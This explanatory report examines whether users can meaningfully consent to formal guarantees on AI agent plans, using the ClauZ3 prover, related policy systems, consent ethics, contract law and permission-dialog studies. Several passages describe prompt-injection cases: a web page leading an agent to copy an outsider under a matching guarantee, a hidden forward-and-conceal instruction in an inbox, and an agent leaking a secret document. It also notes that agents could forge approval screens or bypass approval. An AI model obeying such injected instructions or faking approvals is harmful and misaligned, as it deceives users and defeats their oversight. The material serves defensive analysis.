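# Can people meaningfully consent to formal guarantees about what an AI agent will do?

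## What is a person asked to approve when an agent's plan comes with a proof?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through tool calls, which are uses of software tools to do things like send an email, edit a file or make a payment. Some tool calls have effects that nobody can undo, so agent software often shows an approval request first, a screen where a person can allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, used to request its users' permission at each turn.

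Some experimental systems ask people to approve something different. The agent writes its whole plan as a short program and attaches one or more guarantees to it. A guarantee is a precise statement about what the plan can or cannot do, such as "every email goes to Bob", in a form that a program can check. The program that does the checking, the prover, tests whether the guarantee holds in every possible run of the plan. The person then approves the plan's guarantees, which together make up its agent contract, and does not have to read any code. ("Contract" is a programmer's word for a checkable promise about software. An agent contract is not a legal agreement.)

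Approving a plan that comes with a proof seems better founded than clicking "approve" under a page of code. Whether it amounts to informed consent is a separate question, and it is harder to answer when the person sees only a plain-language summary of the formal guarantee. Philosophers and lawyers have long debated what makes consent valid, and researchers have measured how people treat permission dialogs, legal contracts and formal specifications. To apply that work to this new kind of request, it helps to know exactly what the request contains. ClauZ3, an experimental tool for plans written in Python, provides a complete example.

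### An email to Bob

In the slides that introduce ClauZ3, its developers first show what happens when a user asks an ordinary coding agent to email Bob a status update about the day's software release. The agent writes a script of about twenty lines, and a prompt asks the user whether to allow it. The script emails Bob, but it also emails every address in a setting called `CC_LIST`, whatever that contains on the user's machine, and it fills the message with the latest entries from the project's change log. A user who clicks "yes" has allowed emails to people whose names aren't shown on the screen.

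With ClauZ3 the agent writes a program like this one, which leaves out the import lines:

```python
@clauz3.guarantee(emails.only(["bob@example.com"]))
def main() -> None:
    report = "The release is out"
    send_email("bob@example.com", report)
```

The top line is the guarantee, and the rest is the plan. Both `send_email` and `emails.only` come from a library that someone prepared in advance. `only` is defined by a single expression, `Email.all(lambda e: e.addr in addresses)`, which means that every email has an address on the given list.

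The agent cannot run this program directly. It must submit the program to a command, `clauz3 run`. ClauZ3's *Approval Service* describes the fixed order of steps the command follows, starting with the prover. If the proof fails, the process stops without notifying the user. In an example from the slides, a program has the same guarantee but its body emails Ann, so the prover rejects it and reports the counterexample `addr = "ann@example.com"`. If the proof succeeds, the command bundles the program, its guarantees, the proof result and a digital fingerprint of the program's text into an approval request and sends it to a separate approval service. There the user sees the line `emails.only(['bob@example.com'])`, with the source code collapsed beneath it. The user can approve the request, reject it, or send it back as too vague. Approval produces a receipt, which the command needs before it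 can execute the program and send the email.

### What the proof establishes

Write P for the program and call any one way it could execute a run. The guarantee is then the formula

∀ r ∈ Runs(P), ∀ s ∈ Sends(r): address(s) ∈ {bob@example.com}

In words, every email sent in any run goes to an address on the list, and the list contains only Bob's address.

Testing cannot settle this for most programs because there are too many possible runs to try. The prover uses symbolic execution instead. According to ClauZ3's language reference, it goes through the program with unknown values left as variables and follows both sides of each branch. Each time it meets a call to `send_email`, it records the address and the condition under which the program would reach that call. ClauZ3's *Generic Effect Specs* compares these records to a table with one row per call, and a guarantee to a constraint on the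 rows.

Let x stand for all the unknown values, cᵢ(x) for the condition attached to the i-th recorded email, aᵢ(x) for its address and L for the list. The guarantee becomes a claim about every row:

for all x and every i: if cᵢ(x) is true, then aᵢ(x) ∈ L

The prover passes the opposite claim to Z3, a constraint solver from Microsoft Research. Z3 searches for a counterexample, which is a value of x that makes some cᵢ(x) true while aᵢ(x) lies outside L. If none exists, the guarantee holds. In Bob's case the table has one row, its condition is always true, and its address is the constant "bob@example.com", so a counterexample would require that address to differ from itself, which is impossible.

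The method is more useful for less trivial programs. Suppose the report came from a file, and the program also copied Ann whenever the text was longer than 500 characters. A hundred test runs with short reports would not reveal this. But the table would have a second row, with the condition "longer than 500 characters" and Ann's address, and Z3 would return a long report as the counterexample.

So "proved" means that, under certain assumptions, the solver found no run that violates the guarantee. The prover relies on the description of `send_email` without checking the code inside it, and records that a call with Bob's address sends an email to Bob. If the real function also copied every message to a shared archive, the proof would still go through. The table covers only the kinds of effect that the library describes. ClauZ3's *Effect IR* states that if no row records an effect, the prover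 assumes the effect does not happen. The result is very strong for emails sent through `send_email`, but it guarantees nothing about a program that finds another way to reach the network.

The prover also handles only part of the Python language, and programs outside that part do not run, even if they are harmless. One of the bundled examples has a loop that stops after a fixed number of rounds and a guarantee that is true, but it is rejected because the prover does not support that type of loop. This errs on the side of safety, but it also blocks good plans.

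Even a perfect proof of this guarantee leaves open what the email contains and how many of them Bob receives.

### Who has to be right

ClauZ3's *Concepts* gives each party a level of trust. The agent gets none, so although it writes the program and the guarantees, the prover has to confirm every claim. The user writes nothing and makes the final decision. A "trusted layer engineer" has to get everything right when preparing the trusted layer, a small library of audited code and definitions that the prover assumes to be correct. The library contains the functions with real effects, like `send_email`, and the vocabulary for guarantees, like `only`.

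The vocabulary must be protected as much as the functions, because an agent free to write its own definition of `only` could make the word mean anything. ClauZ3 therefore accepts a guarantee only if it calls a definition already in the trusted layer and fills in plain values, such as a list of addresses. The user can then look up what a term means and rely on it to mean the same thing next time.

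No language model takes part in the check, so an agent cannot persuade the prover. The developers acknowledge that an AI might do the trusted layer engineer's job, which would bring back some of the original worry where the arrangement is most vulnerable. They respond by keeping the layer small enough to audit.

The prover checks that the program satisfies the guarantee, so the user only has to judge whether the guarantee matches what they wanted. Nobody else can make that judgment, and the prover has no access to what the user wanted. Suppose a malicious web page has slipped the agent an instruction to copy an outsider on all mail, an attack called prompt injection. The agent could write a program that emails Bob and the outsider, attach the guarantee `only(["bob@example.com", "mallory@example.com"])`, and obtain a valid proof. ClauZ3's *FAQ* acknowledges that the tool does not stop anyone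 from manipulating the agent. It makes a weak or strange promise visible before the user approves, so the defence depends on the user noticing the second address.

### A screen that the agent cannot touch

To keep the agent from forging approvals, the approval service is a separate process that the user, or the software around the agent, starts and controls. In many coding tools the agent controls the text that the user reads, so it could print a convincing fake dialog, show one guarantee and submit another, or report a yes that the user never gave.

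Approval needs enforcement as well as a trustworthy screen. ClauZ3's draft *User Approval Dialog Design* states, "The dialog is user experience. The receipt check is enforcement." In that design, `send_email` itself would require a receipt that matches the program's fingerprint and covers the particular address, so an agent that got hold of the function by another route could not use it without a valid receipt.

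ClauZ3 does not do this yet, and its documentation is inconsistent about its progress. The FAQ describes approval and receipts as "design notes only", while the slides and the how-to guide describe a working service. The latest release, version 0.2.1 of October 2026, resolves most of this inconsistency. In that version, `clauz3 run` verifies a cryptographic signature on the receipt before it executes the program, and refuses to execute anything if the user has not set up a key for this. (ClauZ3's *Static contract experiments for agent-authored Python*, which describes an earlier release, mentions a returned receipt but no signature.) The functions in the trusted layer still do not check receipts themselves, and there is no hardened sandbox to keep the program away from everything outside that layer.

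The approval step therefore works only if someone configures the surrounding software so that the agent can act through `clauz3 run` and nothing else. ClauZ3 supports five agents, and two of them, Claude and Pi, can run in sessions restricted this way. The other three start only if the user opts into an unrestricted session. For Claude at least, the developers warn that unrestricted mode leaves the agent with tools that can bypass approval.

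They call the project a research experiment and say it is not ready for production, which seems right. It is still useful as a clear example of the idea. Most of its gaps are engineering problems with known kinds of solution, but the user's role in the scheme is a different kind of problem.

### Promising nothing, out loud

An agent may also decline to promise anything. ClauZ3's vocabulary includes a null contract, `emails.no_guarantees()`, which any program satisfies and which therefore constrains nothing. It is included to show the user that the agent is making no promise, so that the user can object. The developers argue in ClauZ3's *Background And Related Work* that an agent attaching this contract is openly asking for broad permission.

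A guarantee protects the user only if the agent attaches it to the program. A program might use both email and a bank account but carry a strict guarantee about the emails and none about the money, and a user who skims the request could easily miss the omission. ClauZ3 addresses this problem with *coverage policies*, in which the trusted layer engineer can list the guarantees a program should carry if it uses a given tool. If the program lacks a recommended guarantee, the approval screen shows a warning. If it lacks a required one, the prover adds that guarantee to the proof and rejects the program if the proof fails.

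Required guarantees cannot take arguments. The engineer can require that no recipient gets two emails, since that rule makes sense for any program, but cannot require `only(["bob@example.com"])` without knowing in advance who the user will want to email. The agent therefore has to supply the part of the agent contract that is specific to the user's request.

If the user accepts `no_guarantees()`, the program runs with only the fixed checks that the trusted layer makes at each call. For example, `send_email` rejects an address with no "@", so a second email can fail after the first has been sent. The developers describe this as a shared decision between user and agent, which the system records and follows. That description is accurate only if the user understood what they gave up by accepting `no_guarantees()`.

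### The ancestor: proof-carrying code

The idea that an untrusted party should supply evidence along with its code goes back to the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) considered how an operating system could safely run code from an unknown source inside its kernel, the core with access to everything. The kernel publishes a safety policy, the supplier sends the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof. They tried this on packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic. Each proof took one to three milliseconds to check and needed checking only once, after which the filter ran at full speed without further supervision.

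*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes the general method. The supplier compiles the program and constructs the proof, which can be slow and difficult. The recipient validates the proof with a short, simple algorithm, and can then run the code any number of times. The recipient has to trust the validation algorithm and the soundness of the policy, but not the supplier. Necula contrasts this with digital signatures, which establish who produced a program, because even reputable people make mistakes and sometimes act in bad faith. If someone alters the code or the proof and the pair still passes validation, the altered code is also safe.

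ClauZ3's developers name Necula's work as their closest ancestor and point out two differences. In Necula's system, the recipient fixed the policy in advance and checked a proof that came with the code. In ClauZ3, the agent proposes the policy and the prover constructs the proof.

For consent, the change that matters most is who writes the policy. In Necula's main case study, the policy is written by a compiler designer who knows precisely how the system lays out its data in memory. The designer writes it once, before any foreign code arrives, and acceptance is mechanical from then on. With ClauZ3, the person using the agent must judge whether the policy is right, and must do so again for each new plan. The record of proof-carrying code is a good reason to believe a validated proof, but it offers no evidence on whether ordinary users can judge the statement that was proved.

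### Rules that people write in advance

One might avoid the problem by keeping the older division of labour and letting an operator, such as the company that deploys the agent, write the rules. Meijer proposes this in *Guardians of the Agents* (2025). In his example, a user asks an agent to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails instructs the agent to forward the summary to an outside address and not mention it. Meijer would have the model write its complete plan before it reads any mail, so that nothing in the inbox can add a step. The plan runs only if a verifier finds that it complies with a separate policy, for instance that text from fetched emails must never appear in the body of a message to an address outside the company.

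Meijer also gives an example in which the proof succeeds but the outcome is a disaster. A user asks for two files, foo.txt and bar.txt, to be deleted. The obvious formal statement of success is that neither file exists afterwards, but a plan that deletes every text file on the machine also satisfies it. The fix is to add a condition that all other files stay as they were. A guarantee like `only` avoids this problem because it limits every email that the program sends, but the prover still checks the statement as written, so it will miss any condition the author forgot to include.

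*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that also starts from rules people set in advance and applies them while the agent works. The rules are written in Datalog, a language for querying databases. A typical rule, `Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)`, blocks an action that sends something outside, has been influenced by an untrusted source, and carries sensitive data. A monitor keeps a graph of which messages and tool results may have influenced which later steps, and checks it before allowing or blocking each action the agent attempts. The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts the monitor receives are accurate.

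In a test with a planted instruction, an agent whose prompt forbade leaks sent a top-secret document to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE in place, it never did. Five trials with one small model are limited evidence, but the blocking also follows from FORGE's design. In a larger comparison on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, FORGE cut the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 83.7% to 62.5%.

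Operators' rules suit an organisation that wants limits no agent can loosen, as ClauZ3's developers say, but they cannot closely fit a single errand. No company policy will contain the line "today, email Bob and nobody else". ClauZ3 also lets users write rules in advance that approve or reject some requests without asking anyone, as the developers explain in *Approval policies*. Somebody still has to understand those rules. Palumbo and colleagues explicitly assume that the policy expresses what the user intends. FORGE can use a language model to translate plain English into Datalog, but they warn that this translation carries no formal guarantee, because the model may drop or invent a clause.

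The timing of the check matters too. A monitor like FORGE's can stop a plan's second email after the first has gone, but by then the agent may already have read things it should not have. A proof beforehand settles whether the whole plan may start, though it does not ensure that the plan will finish, since the mail server can always go down. The prover also has to reason about every branch in advance, in a restricted language, while a monitor deals only with events that have occurred. Meijer and ClauZ3's developers both expect serious systems to combine proofs and monitors. Where a person is supposed to consent, a proof has one clear advantage, which is that the person can consider everything being promised before any of the plan is carried out.

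### Code, guarantee, summary

A user asked to approve the plan can look at up to three things: the code, the formal guarantee, and a plain-language summary. The code describes the plan most fully, but the purpose of the scheme is to spare people from reading it. The formal guarantee, `emails.only(['bob@example.com'])`, is what the prover checked, and its exact meaning depends on a definition in the trusted layer. A summary such as "This program will email only Bob" is the easiest to read, but the prover did not check the summary. ClauZ3's developers list automatic translation of guarantees into plain language as future work, so its users currently approve the formal guarantee itself. The rest of this report uses the email to Bob as its common example because it is about as simple as a guarantee can get.

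## When does saying yes count as informed consent?

A user who clicks "approve" under `emails.only(['bob@example.com'])` has agreed to something, but that agreement may not be informed consent. Most of the theory about the difference comes from medicine, where an operation would be an assault without the patient's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the term as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. An adult who wants to email a colleague normally has that capacity, so the harder questions are whether the consent is voluntary and informed. Philosophers disagree most about what "informed" requires.

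### Authorising a plan and satisfying a rule

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has two different meanings. One is autonomous authorisation, in which a person who has substantial understanding and is substantially free of control by others intentionally authorises someone to do a particular thing. The other is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, for instance because the right signature is on the right form.

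A person can authorise something autonomously without giving legally valid consent, and the reverse is also possible. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old who gives her injured twin a kidney after long discussions with the surgeons. She authorises the operation autonomously, but her consent has no legal effect because people under twenty-one in her state cannot legally consent to surgery. They also cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not.

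ClauZ3's approval receipt records consent that satisfies the rules. It is good evidence that someone at the approval service approved a program with this fingerprint. The receipt would be the same whether the user had studied the guarantee or clicked to approve it while talking on the phone.

An autonomous authorisation requires more of the user. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish it from going along with a proposal, as a patient does when simply obeying a doctor. Someone who authorises an act uses their own authority to give another person permission to proceed, takes on some responsibility for the result, and understands that they are doing both. A user who clicks yes just to get a stopped agent running again is closer to the obedient patient.

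A user can authorise an agent broadly or narrowly. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously leave every treatment decision to a physician, so a user who approves whatever the agent proposes may have validly put it in charge of their email. But the guarantee on the screen played no part in that authorisation. If a malicious web page has hijacked the agent, the user's trust also rests on a false belief about whose instructions the agent is following.

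Institutions still need rules, because they cannot inspect people's minds. Faden and Beauchamp would judge a set of rules by how many autonomous authorisations it produces, how many it wrongly rejects, and how many non-autonomous approvals it accepts. They decline to name a percentage that would make the rules acceptable. They also confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, where it has its history, but grant that the idea could extend to hiring an agent or having an appliance repaired. Nothing in the definition of autonomous authorisation seems to rule out extending it to software.

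### What the yes covers

People always consent to something under a particular description. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, points out that consenting to something under one description doesn't mean consenting to it under another, even when the second follows logically from the first. Someone who agrees to a genetic test without grasping what a positive result would imply may never have agreed to receive the bad news. O'Neill concludes that people fully consent to rather little.

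On O'Neill's account, consenting to a claim doesn't mean consenting to everything that follows from it. This is awkward for formal guarantees, because proving a guarantee also proves its logical consequences. If the prover shows that every email goes only to Bob, it has also shown that Ann gets nothing. On O'Neill's account, a user who approves this guarantee, forgetting that Ann always receives the release report, has consented to "only Bob" but not to leaving Ann out. Practical consequences raise the same problem. The guarantee `only(["team@example.com"])` may hold even though the team's address forwards everything to forty people, some of them outside the company.

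Taken strictly, O'Neill's point would undermine nearly all consent, because nobody foresees every implication of what they agree to. Manson and O'Neill's *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) gives a more workable account, based on what consent is for. People normally expect others not to cut them open, read their medical records or write to colleagues in their name. When they consent, they waive some of these expectations for a particular purpose and keep the rest. Consent depends on successful communication, and it fails mainly when the person asking for it deceives the other person or makes the request in terms they cannot follow.

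On this view, the user waives the expectation that no software will write to Bob in their name today, but still expects the message to be fit to send. An agent that sends Bob forty emails, or fills one with confidential notes, has gone beyond the user's consent even though the guarantee holds.

O'Neill also warns against telling people more as a remedy. In medicine, she argues, people already face more information and fine print than they have time to deal with, and even those with scientific training struggle. An approval screen that showed all the code by default would add to the same problem.

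### How much the person must understand

Research ethics usually requires people to understand everything researchers must disclose to them. By that rule, much medical research proceeds without valid consent, yet few people have called for such trials to stop. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, cite a survey of American cancer patients enrolled in trials, in which 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had been proven the best for their type of cancer, and a further 40% were unsure.

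Millum and Bromwich think the rule itself is mistaken, and they argue from two cases. In both, a researcher tells a volunteer that a drug has risks A and B and may have unknown risks. The drug also has risk C. In the first case nobody has discovered C yet, while in the second the researcher knows about it and doesn't mention it. The volunteer hears and understands the same words both times, yet the consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second, so the volunteer's understanding can't explain the difference. Millum and Bromwich attribute the difference to the researcher's conduct, since withholding C is a way of controlling the volunteer's decision.

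They conclude that disclosure and understanding serve different purposes. Disclosure prevents illegitimate control over the decision. The person asking must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. Understanding is needed only for a yes to count as consent, a view they first set out in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018). The consenter must understand that someone is asking for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what act it would permit. A patient who says yes to a blood draw because he mistakes the request for a question about the traffic has not consented, but a patient who knows that a needle is coming can consent without knowing what it is for.

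This requires little of the email user, who must realise that the screen is asking for permission, that they can refuse, and that saying yes lets the program email Bob. It requires much more of the people who made the screen. Millum and Bromwich say that a researcher who explains a study in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish controls what that person learns as much as if she had said nothing. A company that shows `emails.only(['bob@example.com'])` to customers it knows cannot read code would be open to the same criticism.

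It is also less clear who must disclose the risks. In a clinic, the researcher who asks for consent typically knows the risks too. In ClauZ3, the trusted layer engineer knows what `send_email` does, the agent has read the change log, and the approval service, which asks for consent, has only the information the command sends it. If the engineer knows that `send_email` also archives every message but leaves this out of the library's description, the user is like the volunteer who never hears about risk C, even though nothing on the screen is false.

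Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, thinks the consenter needs to know more than this. In one example, a refugee lies trapped in a damaged shelter and shares no language with the medic who arrives. Moving the refugee carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers would allow a safe rescue but carries a 10% risk that the shelter collapses first, and propping up the structure would crush the refugee's foot. The medic mimes lifting, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has hidden nothing, and the refugee knows what the medic proposes to do, but Dougherty thinks the consent is invalid because the refugee doesn't know the danger or the alternatives. The medic may still act in the refugee's best interests, but cannot justify the choice with the thumbs-up.

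According to Dougherty, valid consent requires a person to be in a good enough position to make the choice, which includes knowing about its major risks, benefits and alternatives. How good that position must be depends on the stakes. Dougherty suggests, for example, that a person should be more sober for some decisions than for others. People can still consent without knowing the less important details. If they had a fair chance to read those details and chose not to, they can take responsibility for missing them, as they do when they tick a box to accept terms of reasonable length. If they tried and failed to understand a detail, they can knowingly accept the risk, provided they have some idea of how likely and how bad the outcomes are.

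The email user can therefore consent without knowing how the subject line will be worded. They do need to know that nobody can recall a sent email, that the guarantee doesn't restrict what the email says, and that they could ask for a narrower promise. Dougherty adds that a refusal can have moral force even when the person understands less than consent would require. It would be sensible for approval screens to follow the same rule, so a confused user's refusal should stop the program even if their approval should not be enough to start it.

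Dougherty's higher bar suits agents better, partly because people also use approvals to catch an agent's bad plans. That reason does not arise in this debate, where philosophers mainly want to know whether the doctor wrongs the patient. If a user ignores the recipient list and a copy of the email goes to `mallory@example.com`, the user may have only themselves to blame, but the approval has still failed to prevent the leak.

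### Terms that nobody reads

Contract law has long had to deal with people who neither read nor understand what they sign. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn proposed an influential solution. He argued that a customer specifically agrees to the few terms the parties negotiated and to the general type of deal. The customer also gives "blanket assent" to the rest of the form, including unread terms, as long as those terms are not unreasonable and do not undercut the negotiated ones. Hillman and Rachlinski, in *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age*, argue that courts should apply the same approach to online contracts, along with the doctrines that let them reject grossly unfair terms and terms that defeat a customer's reasonable expectations.

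In the email case, the user specifically asked for a report to go to Bob. Blanket assent would cover the formatting, the sign-off and the choice of mail server. It would not cover the ordinary coding agent's script that copied everyone in `CC_LIST`, because the recipient was the one thing the user had specified. Most people would probably make the same distinction.

But blanket assent relies on somebody deciding afterwards which terms were unreasonable. A court can refuse to enforce an unfair clause years after the customer signed it, though it can't reverse some of the things an agent does, such as sending an email. Companies also give the same form to millions of customers, so one judge or consumer group that examines it can help them all. By contrast, an agent writes a new agent contract for every plan, and perhaps only the user ever sees it.

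ClauZ3's trusted layer is the closest thing here to a standard form. The definition of `only` stays the same from one request to the next, and one expert review serves everyone who relies on it. Blanket assent looks reasonable for such definitions, but much less so for the values the agent fills in, such as the addresses.

### Passengers, patients and proofs

There is a strong case for requiring users to understand very little. Airline passengers accept a small risk of death without knowing how a wing produces lift, and patients accept anaesthetics without knowing their chemistry. We still treat their consent as meaningful because they know where the plane is going or what the operation is for, and roughly how dangerous it is. By the same reasoning, the user needs to understand what a guarantee permits but can leave it to others to understand how Z3 established it.

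If consent required understanding symbolic execution, almost no one could give it. Faden and Beauchamp, Millum and Bromwich, and Dougherty could all accept that it doesn't. In one of Dougherty's examples, a patient takes a nurse's word that the procedure will be a biopsy, and validly consents to it.

The argument shows that users can leave the proof to the engineers, but it doesn't show that they can consent without understanding the guarantee. A passenger who boards a flight to Lisbon knows the most important fact about it, which is where it is going. The guarantee corresponds to the destination, so users need to understand it themselves. That can be difficult, because a formal statement can permit things its reader never suspects, as Meijer's file-deletion example shows.

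The trust that stands in for technical knowledge must also be warranted. O'Neill, in a 2003 passage quoted in *Medicine is Patriarchal, But Alternative Medicine is Not the Answer*, says that patients must be free of coercion and deception and able to judge that they are. She asks for "extendable information", meaning easy access to the more specific facts behind each layer of explanation. The paper uses this standard to criticize alternative medicine. It argues that alternative medicine's claims fit so poorly with everything else people know about the world that patients have no way to check them and could not expose a practitioner who was deceiving them.

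Airline passengers can meet O'Neill's test without studying engineering. Regulators license the pilots, investigators publish accident reports, and the crew share the passengers' risk. ClauZ3 has some of what similar trust would need. Users can inspect its definitions and source code, which are extendable information, at least for those who can read Python or know someone who can. But it has no long public record of use for an ordinary person to consult.

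A plain-language summary deserves less trust than the proof. If a language model wrote the summary, the user may be unable to tell from the screen whether it matches what the prover checked. The user would then be relying on both the proof and the summary, with good reason to rely only on the proof.

### What the law makes of an approval

Courts often care less about what a person understood than about whether the other side could rely on their yes. In American contract law, a signature creates a contract if the seller could reasonably take it as agreement, and under the "duty to read" courts generally enforce contracts against people who chose to sign without reading (Blasie, 2024, *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable*). In a 2008 case that Blasie cites, a federal court in Pennsylvania noted that a man who could not read a release could have asked someone to translate it.

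Blasie argues that a duty to read makes sense only if the reader could have understood the text. He wants the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, to adopt a statute requiring sellers to make non-negotiable consumer contracts understandable to "the average intended consumer". According to The Regulatory Review's *Mandating Contract Comprehensibility*, a contract that fails this test would be void for lack of assent. Sellers would only have to give people an opportunity to understand, so someone who ignored a clear contract would still be bound by it.

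Blasie has reason to worry about how companies present their terms. He gives the example of AT&T, which wanted its customers to overlook a new clause that forced disputes into arbitration, and tested the whole mailing, from the envelope to the contract itself, with that aim. Critics of his proposal reply that some documents, such as insurance policies, have to be long and complex. Blasie points out that after 22 states redesigned their food-stamp forms, over 650,000 more people signed up within a year. That is encouraging, but filling in an application is a different task from working out what an insurance policy excludes.

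Blasie's duty would not apply to an agent contract, but his test is useful here. A line such as `emails.only(['bob@example.com'])` may be clear to the average programmer but not to the average customer of a shopping assistant.

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, as enacted in the West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction*, goes further by allowing two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the programs did or the terms they reached. Every American state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. If the user's agent writes to accept a price from Bob, a supplier whose ordering software reads his mail, the two programs may have made a contract that neither person has seen.

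Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, reads the section as binding the human principal even without their awareness. The statute's wording is more cautious: a contract "may be formed", and the version in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Automated transaction* leaves the contract's terms to other applicable law. On either reading, a binding contract is not evidence of informed consent. Kadaboina, who once built a system that logged exactly which version of a company's terms each customer had accepted, makes a similar point about records. The log proved that customers had accepted the terms but not that they had understood them, and the median customer spent less than four seconds on the screen.

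European data protection law comes closer to the philosophers' standard. Article 4(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, an organisation that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate it. A written request for consent must be in clear and plain language and distinguishable from other matters. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Anyone judging whether consent was free must also give great weight to whether a service required consent to data processing that it did not need.

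These rules cover people's consent to the use of their own personal data. They do not determine whether a user has validly approved an email, and the user cannot consent on Bob's behalf. Applied to approval requests, though, they would set a demanding standard. A yes to `no_guarantees()` is hardly specific. The right to withdraw consent would be useful before the program runs, or when a permission covers later emails, but it could not undo an email already sent.

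Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), disregard or override the output, and stop the system. An ordinary email assistant would not normally count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked job applicants and emailed the rejections could.

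The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Much commentary gives the 2026 date, which may therefore be outdated.

Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) write in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating or correcting a problem. They warn that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output, and that an agent's confident account of its work may encourage automation bias. A screen that displays "proved" could have a similar effect if the user takes the word to mean the plan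 is a good idea.

### Four conditions

These accounts differ in how strict they are, but they describe much the same ways a yes can fail to be informed consent. An approval can reasonably count as informed consent if the person attends to the request, understands what they are permitting, is not misled, and can refuse without unacceptable consequences.

A user attends if they notice that the screen asks for a decision and look at the guarantee or summary closely enough that an unwelcome address could have led them to refuse. This is stricter than Llewellyn's blanket assent or Dougherty's allowance for people who choose not to read. The requirement is stricter because someone who approves a plan without looking at it cannot catch a bad one.

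The user needs to understand what the guarantee lets the program do, including the main risks it leaves open, but not the proof. A user who understands `emails.only(['bob@example.com'])` can say that the program might send Bob several emails with any content, and that it cannot use `send_email` to write to Ann. They also know they could ask for a narrower guarantee.

The people and software that produce a consent request determine whether it is misleading, so the user's diligence may not help. If a summary describes the formal guarantee wrongly, a user can read it carefully, understand every word, and still not know what the guarantee allows. Omissions can also mislead, as in Millum and Bromwich's example of a lumbar puncture consent form that never mentions headaches. Up to a third of patients get them, but most readers of the form would infer that they are not a risk.

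How hard it is to refuse matters because a person with no tolerable alternative will say yes to almost anything. Threats are the extreme case, but lesser pressures count too. If rejecting a request loses an hour of the agent's work, or brings the same request back every minute, the user may say yes only to get on with the day. ClauZ3 lets users send a request back as too vague, which should be less disruptive for them than abandoning the task. A refusal must also take effect, and it won't if the agent can reach the mail server another way.

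## Do people read approval requests before accepting them?

A user who never reads `emails.only(['bob@example.com'])` cannot give informed consent to it, even if the line is clear and accurate. Researchers studied how people handle similar requests long before AI agents existed. They have found that people often accept without reading, but take much more care over some requests than others.

### Phones, browsers and cookie banners

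In 2011, Android phones showed a list of permissions, such as "full Internet access" or "read phone state and identity", whenever someone installed an app. The user could accept all of them or cancel. Google did not review the apps, so users had to rely heavily on the list to judge them. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues reported that few people read it. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install a coupon app on their own phones in a coffee shop. To avoid making anyone unusually cautious, they introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention security. Of the 24 people whose attention they recorded, four looked at the permissions, ten did not look but knew the list was there, and ten did not know it existed. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app, close to the 17% observed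 in the coffee shop.

Survey respondents who said they had looked at the permissions still got most of the questions about them wrong. They answered 30% correctly, against 19% for everyone else, and only 3% of all respondents answered all three of their questions correctly. In the coffee shop, the researchers asked people whether an app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. One man who had done some Android programming got it wrong because he didn't know whether texting had its own permission. To work out what an app cannot do, a user has to know which permissions exist but aren't on its list. A user has the same trouble with an agent contract that limits emails but doesn't mention the bank account.

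More than half of the survey respondents said they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions, but only five of the 25 people interviewed could give details. Two of those five could explain few or none of the permissions on their own phones, so even refusing a request doesn't prove that someone understood it.

Two years earlier, Böhme and Köpsell had run a much larger experiment on 80,000 people who had gone out of their way to protect their privacy by using an online privacy tool. Each person saw one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. According to *Trained to accept?* (2010), the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice made them less likely to consent. The researchers argue that people had seen so many licence agreements, which offer no real choice, that they clicked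 yes to anything that looked like one.

Browser warnings produced better results. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from Firefox and Chrome to study how people responded to more than 25 million real warnings. Some warned of sites known to spread malware or steal passwords (phishing), and others appeared because the browser could not confirm a site's identity (certificate warnings). The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

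| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The browser warnings about malware and phishing filled the whole page, advised people not to continue, and were almost never wrong. Most people turned back, so ordinary users do heed some security messages. But to turn back, they only had to trust the browser's advice. An agent's approval request usually comes with no advice, so the user has to work out alone whether the action is a bad idea.

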